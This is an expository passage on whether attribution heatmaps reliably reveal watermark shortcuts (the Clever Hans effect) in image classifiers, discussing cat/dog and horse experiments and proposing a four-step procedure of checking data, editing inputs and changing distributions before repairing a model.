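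The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had one, so the watermark changed their outputs and some attribution to it was correct. The networks trained with an uninformative watermark provide better evidence, since their AUC hardly changed. But they may have used the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal behind it, as the two-microphone model subtracts the fan noise. An attribution to such a suppressor describes the computation accurately, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of a shortcut.

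Ignoring the signs also removes information. Suppose two watermark pixels have attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 for "dog" in one network, and 0.5 and −0.5 in another. The watermark supports "dog" in the first network and has no net effect in the second, but the average absolute attribution is 0.5 in both. In the randomisation test of gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs depended much more on the weights than the outlines did. Signed attributions for each class might therefore have distinguished the networks better, and one could check this with the same networks and pictures. They would not fully solve the problem, because the sign can depend on the propagation rule, and an unfamiliar object can push the output towards one class without any learned association.

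The truck pictures are evidence that the attributions do not depend on the picture alone. CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins were tested on the same pictures with the same explanation method, and all three used a version of ResNet-50. If the logo's conspicuousness had determined the result, all three explanations should have highlighted it. However, Kauffmann and colleagues illustrated the result with selected pairs of pictures, whereas Clark and colleagues measured averages over 1,440 test pictures per split.

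The horse pictures seem to support the same conclusion, because the heatmaps highlighted the tag for only one of the two classifiers. But the researchers used different propagation rules for the two classifiers, which could explain part of the difference. The controlled study tested neural networks, whereas the tag in the original case had misled a Fisher vector classifier. It used one simple type of network with default settings, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures might behave differently.

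High certainty that a heatmap highlights a watermark does not establish that the network relies on it. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) used heatmaps that show how certain each highlighted region is, and took high certainty on the horse watermark as confirmation of the Clever Hans effect. But heatmaps for the cat and dog networks highlighted the watermark on average across many training runs, including runs where it was uninformative. Heatmaps from different networks can therefore agree because of a property of the picture that affects them all.

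### From a heatmap to a test

Lapuschkin and colleagues did not rely on the heatmap alone, so the 2026 results do not overturn their conclusion about the copyright tag. They do show why the later steps were necessary. The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. *Find a candidate.* Compute signed heatmaps for many pictures and group them with SpRAy. Compare them with the output of an edge detector. If the two look alike, the highlighted region is weak evidence even for a hypothesis.
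2. *Check the data.* Count how often the candidate appears in each class. A watermark on half of the pictures in every class says nothing about the class by itself, even if the model uses it to remove noise. Haufe and colleagues argue that recognising such associations is a prerequisite for finding confounders, and that common attribution methods cannot do it.
3. *Edit the input.* Remove the object from pictures that contain it and add it to pictures of other classes, then record the change in each class score. Do the same with an unrelated mark of similar size and brightness, because any unfamiliar object may disturb the output. A shortcut should move the score towards the associated class more than the unrelated mark does.
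4. *Change the distribution.* Test the model on data in which the object is equally common in all classes. If possible, also train a new model on such data and compare the two.

In the cat and dog experiment, testing the networks on data with an uninformative watermark revealed the learned shortcut more clearly than the epsilon rule's attributions did. Networks that had learned the shortcut had an AUC of 0.79 on these data, compared with 0.89 for networks trained with an uninformative watermark. The epsilon rule gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.97 in the first group and 1.76 in the second, but 2.32 in networks trained without a watermark.

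The tests should come before any attempt to repair the model. Clark and colleagues warn that if a network only subtracts out a watermark, forcing it to ignore the watermark could make it less accurate without removing any shortcut.
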